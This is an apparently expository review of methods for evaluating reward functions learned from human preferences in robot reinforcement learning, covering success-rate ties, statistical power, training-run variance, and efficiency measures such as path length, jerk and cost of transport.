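# Evaluating learned reward functions from human preferences beyond task success

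## How a reward is learned from preferences and then tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step. Someone has to write the rule that produces this number, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

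Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces a handwritten reward function with a learned one. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each. A neural network learns a reward function from those choices, and the agent trains on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique from simulated robots and video games to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Robots and simulated bodies remain good for studying it because anyone can watch what the agent does.

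Researchers have proposed many ways to fit such a reward, and they usually rank them by training an agent with each one and measuring how well it does its task. This is a reasonable test of whether a method works at all, but it helps much less when two methods do about equally well, since the two agents may still behave quite differently. For example, one robot arm may open a drawer in a single pull, while another jerks at the handle, lets go, moves away and comes back. The first arm's smoother movement doesn't by itself show that its reward was better, which is harder to determine.

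### One task, step by step

Opening a drawer is a standard test. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) includes it among 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a Sawyer robot arm.

The simulation runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the state, 39 numbers that give the position of the hand, how far the gripper is open, the positions and orientations of the objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the position of the goal. The agent then outputs an action of four numbers, three to move the hand and one to control the gripper fingers. The simulator computes the physics and returns the next state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to end. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) still uses four-number actions and rollouts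 of at most 500 steps.

A reward function gives each of those steps a number. Meta-World provides one for every task, with values from 0 to 10. The agent gets partial credit for stages such as reaching an object, grasping it and moving it into place, and 10 means the task is solved. A reward function written by the benchmark's designers is called the ground-truth reward.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, which is the sum of the rewards over a rollout with later rewards counted for less:

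$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.99. A reward at step 100 then counts for 37% of what it would at the start, and one at step 400 for about 2%. So the agent gains by opening the drawer early, even though the reward has no term for speed.

### The training loop

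Christiano and colleagues developed a procedure for training an agent from a person's preferences instead of a ground-truth reward. Most later methods follow this template.

At first the policy is random and the arm flails. A program cuts segments of one to two seconds out of the rollouts and shows the person two at a time. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. After the person has made some choices, the program trains a network, the learned reward, to assign rewards so that the preferred segments tend to have higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize the learned reward. The arm gets better, perhaps good enough to touch the handle now and then, and its new rollouts supply new pairs for the person to judge.

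Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, continuously passing rollouts, choices and reward updates between them. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and they asked questions less often as training went on. To choose the questions, they trained three copies of the reward network on different samples of the choices and showed the person the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most. They acknowledged that this was a crude way to find informative questions and that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

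The repetition matters because when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the choices at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. Fresh choices about the agent's current behaviour correct such errors as they appear, but they also keep changing the reward function while the policy trains on it. The final policy is therefore a product of every version of the learned reward, although researchers may have saved only the last one.

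### From choices to numbers

People give choices, while training needs a number for every step. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r$ for the learned reward. The model's probability that a person prefers the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

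where $s$ and $a$ are the state and the action at each step. Suppose that in one clip the gripper closes on the drawer handle, and the learned rewards over that clip add up to 3. In the other clip the hand hovers nearby, and they add up to 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%.

Fitting penalises bad predictions. If the person chose the gripping clip, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person chose the hovering clip, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31. For a tie, it is the average of the two penalties. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that a tenth of all answers are random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the 73% to 71%.

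Two learned rewards can fit the same set of choices equally well and still give different numbers to most individual steps. Sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so the choices don't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed mean and spread. A single choice also doesn't show which moment of a clip earned the reward. A total of 3 may come from one step at which the gripper closes, or from equal small amounts at each step of the approach. The formula doesn't discount rewards within a clip, so a good event counts the same at the beginning as at the end.

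### People and scripted teachers

Most judges in the 2017 experiments were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and took three to five seconds per answer. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to look first at whether its centre moved to the right and to use its height only to break ties. Each simulated robot task required about 700 answers.

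Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with those of a scripted teacher, a program that looks up the ground-truth reward of both segments and prefers the higher total. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant task, where people did clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer an Ant that stood upright, and this taught the agent more than the small bonus for standing in the ground-truth reward. The comparison is rough because each human curve comes from a single run, while the program's curves average five, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the tasks. Still, the Ant task is a clear example of people adding something to a learned reward that the benchmark's own reward expressed badly.

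Scripted teachers won out anyway, for practical reasons. They answer at once, cost nothing and give the same answer next year. Their weakness is that they are too good. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around scripted teachers with deliberate flaws, each of them a small change to a perfect one that they call the Oracle:

- Stoc chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Faced with totals of 3 and 2, it picks the worse segment 27% of the time.
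- Mistake judges perfectly and then reports the wrong answer in 10% of cases.
- Skip refuses to answer when both segments fall below a threshold of reward, like a person who sees nothing worth preferring.
- Equal declares a tie when the two totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the latest steps. Each step back in time counts for 0.9 of the one after it, so the first step of a 50-step segment counts for less than 1% of the last.

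Lee and colleagues trained agents with PrefPPO, which is Christiano's approach with a newer training algorithm, and PEBBLE, which lets the agent explore on its own before the first question and recomputes the rewards for all its past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Both methods worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, so the harm seems to come mostly from wrong answers rather than missing ones. On a hard task with a four-legged body, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were even more useful than the Oracle, which must pick a side however small the difference.

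The flawed teachers all base their choices on the ground-truth reward, sometimes misreading it, and have no separate preferences about the quality of behaviour. Errors aside, they prefer a smooth pull on the drawer to a jerky one only if the ground-truth reward gives the smooth pull a higher total. If an agent trained on their choices moves gracefully, it did not learn to do so from a teacher that valued grace for its own sake.

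### The usual test tasks

Most experiments draw on a handful of simulated tasks, and these differ in what they report.

Manipulation studies commonly use Meta-World, where the main metric is the success rate. Yu and colleagues introduced a separate test of success because the value of the reward does not directly show how successful a policy is. The test usually requires the object to come within a few centimetres of its goal, such as 5. The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, the official guide to scoring, specifies 50 rollouts per task for agents trained on the standard task sets, and counts a rollout as a success if it meets the test at any step. The example code ends the rollout at that step. A rollout that opens a drawer at step 60 therefore gets the same score as one that opens it at step 490, as would one in which the arm pulled the drawer open and then knocked it shut.

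McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that the Meta-World benchmark has had two sets of ground-truth rewards, and that the newer set at some point overwrote the older one without documentation. In the task of picking up an object and placing it, the older reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the newer one at 10. When the researchers trained the same algorithm, PaCo, on the same ten tasks with the same test of success, it succeeded 26% of the time with the older rewards and 74% with the newer ones. They suspect the newer rewards are easier to learn from largely because their scale is similar from task to task. In preference learning, the "ground-truth reward" therefore depends on which version of Meta-World the experimenter installed, and so do the preferences a scripted teacher gives.

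Robosuite is another collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and researchers usually report success rates on it too. Kaufmann and colleagues list a published dataset of real human preferences for Robosuite, which later researchers can use instead of recruiting judges.

Locomotion tasks are scored differently, by return. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or a quadruped, for a fixed 1,000 steps. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) explains that each step earns close to 1 when the body is doing what it should, so the return falls between 0 and 1,000. The older Gym-MuJoCo tasks, named after a software library and the physics engine it uses, include HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Hopper and Walker2d. They are also scored by return, which is computed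 from quantities such as position and velocity.

Neither family usually has a yes-or-no test of success. The cheetah, for example, has no finish line to reach. Two methods tie on these tasks when they earn the same return, but very different behaviors can produce the same return, just as they can produce the same success rate. A walker that scores 700 out of 1,000 may have walked perfectly for 700 steps and then lain on the ground, or it may have shuffled along for the whole episode, earning 70% of the maximum reward at each step.

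The experimenter also chooses what goes into the return. The original Gym tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, meaning forceful use of the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. They also stopped rollouts from ending when the body fell over, since an early end would have given the agent information about the task that didn't come from the human judges, and used a penalty for falling instead. Both changes made the test of preference learning fairer, but the first also removed effort from the score, so an agent could thrash its way forward without being penalized.

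### When the scores agree

All of these evaluations use what Kaufmann and colleagues call the rollout method. The researcher trains a policy on the learned reward, runs it, and scores the rollouts with the ground-truth reward. The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of working out a reward function from demonstrations. Where no ground-truth reward exists, a person can examine the behaviour instead, as Christiano and colleagues did when they taught the Hopper to do backflips. Both approaches test the reward indirectly, through the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

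To compare results across tasks, Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward. A normalised return of 1 means that learning from choices did not reduce the average return. On Meta-World, they use the success rate instead.

Reward-learning methods that work differently can reach the same return. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares PEBBLE with five extensions on a task in which a quadruped has to walk. With 500 choices from a perfect scripted teacher, plain PEBBLE reached a normalised return of 0.56, while four of the extensions each reached 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 over ten runs. Two of the four are variants of the paper's own method, in which the reward network also learns to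 predict what happens next in the simulation. The other two are RUNE, which has the agent explore where the learned reward is uncertain, and Meta-Reward-Net, which takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward.

With only 50 choices, the four methods' results differed: 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net, 0.65 and 0.31 for the two variants of Metcalf's method, and 0.44 for RUNE. So the methods were not interchangeable, even though they tied at 500. Even the results at 50 are hard to use as measures of the learned rewards, because Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, which mixes how fast an agent learned with how well it walked in the end. RUNE also changes how the agent explores, as well as the choices it learns from.

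At 500 choices, all four quadrupeds earned the same score. They may have used different gaits, and each was trained on a different learned reward, so the score alone doesn't show which method learned the better reward.

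## What a tie in success rate means

Two reward-learning methods usually count as tied on manipulation tasks when their success rates are about the same. How much we can conclude about the methods from a tie depends on the test's definition of success and on the number of rollouts and training runs used to estimate each rate.

### Success at any step or at the last step

A success test divides the simulator's states into those that count as done and those that don't. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, a benchmark of tasks for two robot arms, use thresholds on such things as an object's position or whether two objects touch. For the drawer, write $d_t$ for the distance between the drawer and its open position at step $t$, and $\varepsilon$ for the threshold, say 3 cm. A rollout passes through hundreds of states, so the test also needs a rule about when to check. Two simple rules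 are

$$\text{any step: } \min_{0 \le t \le T} d_t \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{last step: } d_T \le \varepsilon$$

A rollout that passes at the last step also passes under the any-step rule, so the any-step rate is never lower than the last-step rate. The difference between them is the share of rollouts in which the agent meets the goal at some step but not at the last. Suppose two policies each open the drawer in 45 of 50 rollouts, but one always leaves it open and the other knocks it shut again in 10 of those rollouts. Under the any-step rule both score 90%, but under the last-step rule the second scores only 70%. Meta-World's guide uses the any-step rule, so a researcher who follows it would count these two policies as equal.

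The last-step rule also has a weakness, since an arm that repeatedly opens and closes the drawer passes or fails depending on when time runs out. A test could instead require the drawer to stay open for, say, 20 steps in a row, but someone would also have to choose that number.

Success rate also depends on the time limit, which varies between papers on the same benchmark. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) uses Meta-World rollouts of up to 500 steps, while *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 250 in its online experiments. A policy that always takes 300 steps to open the drawer would score 100% with the longer limit and 0% with the shorter one.

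### Four reasons for the same score

Two policies can tie because the researcher ran too few rollouts to see a difference, because both are close to the maximum score, because they behave alike, or because they behave differently in ways the test doesn't measure.

The number of rollouts is the easiest of these to check. If two policies have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of rollouts each of them needs is roughly

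$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it detects a real difference four times out of five. For rates of 90% and 95%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each policy needs about 430 rollouts. With the more usual 50 rollouts each, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 16%. Fifty rollouts give 80% power only when the gap is very wide, such as 90% against 68%.

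So "no significant difference" after 50 rollouts mostly reflects the small size of the experiment. Showing that two policies succeed about equally often is even harder, because the researcher has to choose a margin in advance and collect enough data to rule out any larger gap. If both policies truly succeed 90% of the time, ruling out a gap of more than five percentage points takes about 620 rollouts each, again with 80% power.

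More rollouts help much less when scores are at or near the limit of the scale. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on Meta-World, and four of them scored between 96% and 99% on the window-closing task. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, on a pole-balancing task. Both policies earned the maximum possible reward in every rollout, so even 1,000 rollouts of each could not show a difference between them. Policies can also tie at the bottom of the scale. On a RoboEval task in which two arms lift a tray, three policies had 0% success, but on average they completed 47%, 46% and 35% of the task's stages.

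Two policies may also tie because they do the same thing. For example, if one learned reward equals another plus 100 at every step, both rewards rank all rollouts of a fixed length identically, and training on either should lead to the same behaviour. But a tie doesn't show that two rewards are equivalent, because very different rewards can also produce a tie when something other than the reward largely determines what the policy does.

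Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, ran a check that makes this vivid. Their method learns a reward from as few as ten choices and then trains a policy offline, which means on a fixed collection of recorded rollouts, without letting the agent try anything new. Offline algorithms usually discourage the policy from straying far from the recorded behaviour. The researchers ran the same algorithm on the same recordings with three deliberately useless rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the ground-truth reward with its sign flipped, so that good steps cost the agent points. Their scores are normalised returns:

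| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Flipped reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

On soccer, training on the exact opposite of the right reward did as well as training on the learned one, within the margin of error. On the push task, so did training on a reward of zero everywhere. A tie between two reward-learning methods on either task would therefore be almost no evidence about their rewards. A tie on the sweep task would be stronger evidence, because none of the useless rewards came close to the learned one there. Training on useless rewards is an easy check, and it seems worth running before drawing conclusions from a tie in offline training.

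### Why the training run is the unit

Counting rollouts is the right way to compare how often two trained policies succeed. Evaluating reward learning means comparing which method tends to produce good policies, and each training run gives only one policy per method. Another run starts from different random network weights, explores differently and shows the judge different clips, so it produces a different learned reward and a different policy.

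If a researcher trains $k$ policies with a method and runs $m$ rollouts of each, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{k\,m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread of true success rates between runs and $p$ is the average rate. Extra rollouts shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more training runs.

Katkuri and colleagues show how large the first term can be. Their judge is GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text), which ranks several still images of the scene by how far the task has progressed. They fitted rewards to the rankings in two ways. One uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings, and the other breaks each ranking into pairs and uses Bradley-Terry itself. In a small experiment on opening a drawer,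 with one ranking of three images per round of training, they trained five policies with each method and tested each policy on 20 rollouts:

| Way of fitting | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings | 0% | 65% | 15% | 85% | 80% | 49% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 55% |

Someone who had trained only one policy per method could have reported a tie or an 85-point win for either pairs or whole rankings. The standard error of the 55% average is 23 points when calculated from the five runs, but it would be 5 points if the 100 rollouts behind that average were independent.

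The main experiment used four rankings per round, and the results were steadier. On the drawer task, all eight preference-based methods averaged between 74% and 92%. Katkuri and colleagues used the training run as the unit in their statistical tests. They compared fitting whole rankings with fitting pairs on three tasks, with rankings of three, four and five images. Only one of these nine comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. On the button-pressing task with rankings of five, whole rankings reached 26% and pairs 7%, with a p-value of 0.045. Even if the two methods did not differ, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, which raised it to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues still treat the result as a sign that whole rankings can help, which seems generous.

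Five runs are too few to settle small differences. The best method on the drawer task had a standard error of 4.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gap between two methods with 80% power would take roughly 75 training runs of each. Nobody in this field runs nearly that many, so most close results in preference learning are ties because there are too few runs to separate the methods, whether or not the methods are equally good.

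### How recent papers present their results

Taranovic and colleagues used ten runs per method, which is more than most. Their method, PAWS, learns from preferences how much better each action is than the alternatives, and updates the policy on whole segments instead of single steps. They tested each policy on 25 rollouts at regular points during training, averaged the success rate over eight neighbouring points and reported the highest average. Cho and colleagues used four runs and similarly reported the best average over a window of 200 rollouts.

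Taking the peak has two drawbacks. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value, and by more when a method's results fluctuate more. Finding the peak also requires the benchmark's own success test, which someone with only human preferences would not have when deciding when to stop training. Katkuri and colleagues instead report the policy at the end of training, which avoids both problems but penalises a method that peaks early.

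With 500 preferences, the two versions of PAWS, which use different kinds of neural network, averaged 78.2% and 78.3% success over ten tasks. The best competing method, Preference Transformer, averaged 73.5%, but on the peg-insertion task it scored 80%, compared with 81% and 82% for PAWS. Taranovic and colleagues also collected choices from ten people and trained each of the ten runs on a different person's choices. The spread between runs therefore includes disagreement between people, as it should if the claim is about people in general. On the button-pressing task, the two versions of PAWS reached 57% and 56% and Preference Transformer reached 55%, each give or take almost 6 points.

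Yang and colleagues use many of the same Meta-World tasks, but their main results give only normalised returns over five runs, not success rates. Their 79.9 for sliding a plate therefore can't be compared with the 78% that PAWS reached on the same task. The main comparisons in all four papers use success or return, and none of them uses path length or jerk to separate methods that tie.

Success and return can also rank methods differently. Cho and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a door using PPL, a method that learns the policy directly from preferences, without a separate reward network, and accounts for which policy produced each segment. PPL earned the highest return of the four methods tested but had a fairly low success rate. On one of the four datasets, it opened the door in 39% of rollouts, compared with 48% for both a method that learns a reward first and one that imitates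 the preferred segments. The researchers concluded that the environment's reward function is imprecise enough for an agent to exploit.

Because Meta-World gives partial credit, one policy can earn a higher return than another while succeeding less often. For example, one policy might always open the door most of the way and hold it there, earning 6 of a possible 10 per step for 250 steps, or 1,500 in total. Another might open the door fully by step 100 in half of its rollouts and earn 10 per step from then on, also 1,500 in total, but earn next to nothing in the other half. The first policy would have about twice the average return of the second but a success rate of zero.

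Cho and colleagues generated the preferences in this experiment with a network trained on the ground-truth reward, rather than collecting them from people, so any flaw in that reward could carry over into the preferences. PPL may have learned those preferences more accurately than the other methods did, and had a lower success rate as a result. A lower success rate therefore doesn't always mean that a method learned less from its preferences.

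### RoboEval: what equal success rates can hide

RoboEval provides the strongest evidence that similar success rates can hide different behaviour. Wang and colleagues built eight simulated tasks for two robot arms, such as lifting a pot, packing a box and turning a valve, each with three or four variations in the objects' starting position and orientation. They also collected more than 3,000 demonstrations from people controlling the arms in virtual reality.

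They used these demonstrations to train six policies by imitation. They trained ACT and Diffusion Policy from scratch on one task at a time. The other four, GR00T, X-VLA and two versions of Pi-0.5, are large pretrained models that the researchers adapted to the tasks. RoboEval didn't collect human preferences between clips or train any policy on a learned reward, so it can show that success rates don't capture differences in behaviour, but it can't connect those differences to the quality of a reward.

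The benchmark records 13 measures besides success. One is task progression, the share of a task's stages that the policy completes. The others cover time and path length, jerk, collisions, dropped objects, and how well the two arms match each other in height and speed. Across eight tasks, this gives 104 comparisons between policies. The policy with the highest success rate on a task was also the best in only 34 of them, or 33%.

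If success were unrelated to the other measures, the most successful of the six policies would still lead in about one comparison in six, or 17 of 104. The actual count is higher, so success is related to the rest of behaviour, but only weakly. The 13 measures also overlap. The three kinds of path length are almost perfectly correlated, as are the two kinds of jerk and the two measures of time, so the benchmark has closer to nine separate measures. Jerk in particular lowers the total, because ACT had the lowest jerk of both kinds on all eight tasks but the highest success rate on only one. The most successful policy therefore led in only 2 of the 16 jerk comparisons.

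The clearest single case is the task of packing a box, where Pi-0.5 and ACT had similar success rates:

| Packing a box | Pi-0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.13 |
| Stages completed | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Hand jerk (m/s³) | 27.6 | 6.8 |
| Hand path length (m) | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Steps per rollout | 567 | 614 |
| Collisions between parts of the robot | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Pi-0.5 moved with four times as much jerk and covered 2.7 times the distance, although it took slightly fewer steps. All of RoboEval's success rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 rollouts per policy. Determining whether 54% is better than 48% would take nearly 1,100 rollouts per policy. But the existing rollouts clearly show the gap in jerk, with margins of error of only about 1 m/s³ on either side. The policies therefore tied both because there were too few rollouts to separate their success rates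 and because the success test ignores ways in which their behavior differed.

Unsuccessful policies can differ just as much. On stacking two blocks, GR00T succeeded in 4% of rollouts and Diffusion Policy in 6%, but GR00T's robot hit itself 23.6 times per rollout, compared with 2.0 times for Diffusion Policy's. When packing the box, GR00T made no measurable progress in 66% of rollouts, while ACT's failures were spread over the later stages of gripping the box and closing it.

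These comparisons are weakened by including failed rollouts in the averages. In a failed rollout, the arm may keep moving until the time limit, which lengthens its path, or it may hardly move, which makes the path short and the jerk low. On stacking blocks, ACT had the shortest path and the least jerk of all six policies while failing 82% of the time and using 877 steps on average, so inactivity may explain part of both results. When packing the box, both policies failed about half the time. Failed rollouts can distort the difference in path length more than the difference in jerk, because path length adds up over the rollout while jerk is averaged over its steps. A fairer comparison would use only the starting positions from which both policies succeed.

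Wang and colleagues also calculated how much each measure varied across the six policies relative to its average, and success rate varied the most. This counts in its favour, though the variation partly reflects the set of policies, whose success rates ran from 0% to 72%. Success rate is good at distinguishing strong policies from very weak ones, but reward-learning researchers more often need to distinguish between two strong ones.

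### Testing measures richer than success

A researcher with several measures still needs to know how many rollouts are enough. Snyder and colleagues developed N-SCORE, a test that works with any measure that has a lower and an upper limit. The researcher can check the result after every pair of rollouts and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a difference by chance.

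The test works like a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The researcher rescales the measure to run from 0 to 1 and begins with a stake of $X_0 = 1$. After each pair of rollouts, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one, the stake changes to

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,[\,1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\,]$$

where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the stake at risk. The program sets $\xi$ from earlier results, before it sees the new pair. If the stake ever reaches 20, the researcher stops and concludes that the new policy has the higher average. When the new policy is in fact no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that it reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks.

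The formula also shows why a more detailed measure can reduce the number of pairs needed. A pair in which both policies succeed or both fail leaves the stake unchanged under a yes-or-no score, but can still change it if the score gives partial credit. If both policies fail but the new one completes 80% of the stages and the old one 50%, betting half the stake increases it by 15%, and 22 such pairs in a row bring it past 20.

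Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing results for a robot policy pretrained on many tasks and a policy trained from scratch on one. In simulation, a fixed plan of 200 rollouts per policy on each of five tasks would have required 2,000 rollouts in total. The best sequential test for yes-or-no success needed 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598. On real robots, the fixed plan required 500 rollouts, the success test 376 and N-SCORE 286. For cutting an apple, the success test could not find a difference between the policies after 50 rollouts of each, while N-SCORE with partial credit found one after 29. One task in simulation and one on real robots remained undecided with either measure. This doesn't prove that the policies tied on those tasks, because the test cannot show that two policies are equal.

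These experiments cover partial credit, progress scores and return. The paper names smoothness as another possible use, but jerk has no upper limit, so a researcher would have to choose a cap beforehand and count anything above it as the maximum. With a cap of 100 m/s³, the average difference in jerk between Pi-0.5 and ACT when packing a box becomes 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a test that bets the full stake each time would need about 16 pairs with that difference to reach a conclusion. With a cap of 1,000 m/s³, the difference becomes 0.02, and reaching the same conclusion would take about 146 pairs.

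N-SCORE also assumes that the trials are independent. Rollouts of one trained policy meet this assumption only if the question is about that policy. Snyder and colleagues separated policies trained with the algorithms PPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah after eight rollouts each. This shows that one trained policy earns more reward than another, but showing that one algorithm is better would take more training runs. To compare two reward-learning methods, a researcher would have to enter one score per training run. The stake can at most double with each pair, so with the usual five runs per method, the new method would have to win every pair by about 82 points out of 100 for the test to show that it is better.

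## Efficiency in time, distance and effort

When two agents open a drawer equally often, one may still finish sooner, move its arm a shorter distance or use less energy. A simulator already tracks the positions, speeds and forces needed to compute these measures, so adding them to an evaluation takes almost no extra work. Using them as evidence about a learned reward is harder, because an agent's speed also depends on how heavily training discounts later rewards and on whether a rollout ends when the agent succeeds.

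### Time and distance

The simplest measure of time is the number of steps until the agent first passes the success test. With $d_t$ for the drawer's distance from its open position and $\varepsilon$ for the threshold, as before, it is

$$T_{\text{done}} = \min\{t : d_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

A failed rollout has no completion step, which causes trouble when researchers average the results. The completion step also doesn't show whether a slow agent moved steadily or hesitated at the handle. Researchers need a record of the agent's progress over time to tell the difference.

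Distance has two common versions:

$$L_{\text{hand}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \qquad\qquad L_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert q_t - q_{t-1} \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the position of the hand in metres and $q_t$ is the list of joint angles in radians. The first sum is the Cartesian path length and the second is the joint path length. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the hand's path length for manipulation tasks, along with the time to completion and the length of the whole attempt, including any recovery from mistakes. The two path lengths can differ because an arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, though they were almost perfectly correlated in RoboEval. Both sums should stop at $T_{\text{done}}$ so that they don't include movement after the drawer is open.

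A long path may only mean that the agent started far away. Researchers who study navigation, in which a robot has to reach a place or an object, therefore compare each path with the shortest possible one. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{successes}} \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

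$N$ is the number of rollouts, including failures, but the sum covers only the successful ones. For rollout $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ is the length of the path taken. An agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does an agent that takes the shortest path half the time and fails otherwise. Anderson and colleagues also encourage researchers to report the distribution of the path ratio, which would distinguish these two agents. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key metric.

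The same ratio would work for the drawer if someone could determine the shortest path. If the hand starts 30 cm from the handle and the drawer must slide 20 cm, the hand must travel at least 50 cm. A hand that travels 60 cm then has a ratio of 0.83, and one that lets go, moves away and comes back, travelling 150 cm in total, has a ratio of 0.33. But the straight line to the handle may pass through the cabinet, so 50 cm may not be achievable. Even in navigation, the reference path is often an estimate. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft, finds its reference paths on a simplified map and samples the agent's position only about once a second, which can hide small detours.

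The shortest path isn't always the quickest. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) considers a wheeled robot that drives at up to 0.25 m/s and turns at up to 10 degrees per second. Stopping to turn 90 degrees takes nine seconds, enough time to drive 2.25 m, so a wide curve is often faster than a sharp corner. Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) still scores the sharp corner higher because the path is shorter, and it doesn't penalise pauses, which add no distance. The paper replaces SPL's shortest possible path length and actual path length with the fastest possible time and the actual time. On a real robot, an agent that could drive and turn at once was 35% faster than one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

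### Effort

For locomotion, the usual measure of effort is the cost of transport, which divides the energy a robot uses by its weight and the distance it covers:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{m g d} = \frac{P}{m g v}$$

$E$ is energy, $m$ the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $d$ the distance, $P$ the average power and $v$ the average speed. The units cancel, so the figure can be used to compare robots of different sizes. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates power from each joint's torque times its speed, as most such studies do.

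The most efficient gait depends on the robot's speed. In *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trotting at 0.5 m/s had an energy cost of 1.09, compared with 1.49 for pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. At 2 m/s, pronking was more efficient, at 1.08 compared with 1.16 for trotting. A controller that adapted the gait used 15% to 21% less energy than the best fixed gait at each speed. Two walkers may therefore differ in efficiency only because they move at different speeds.

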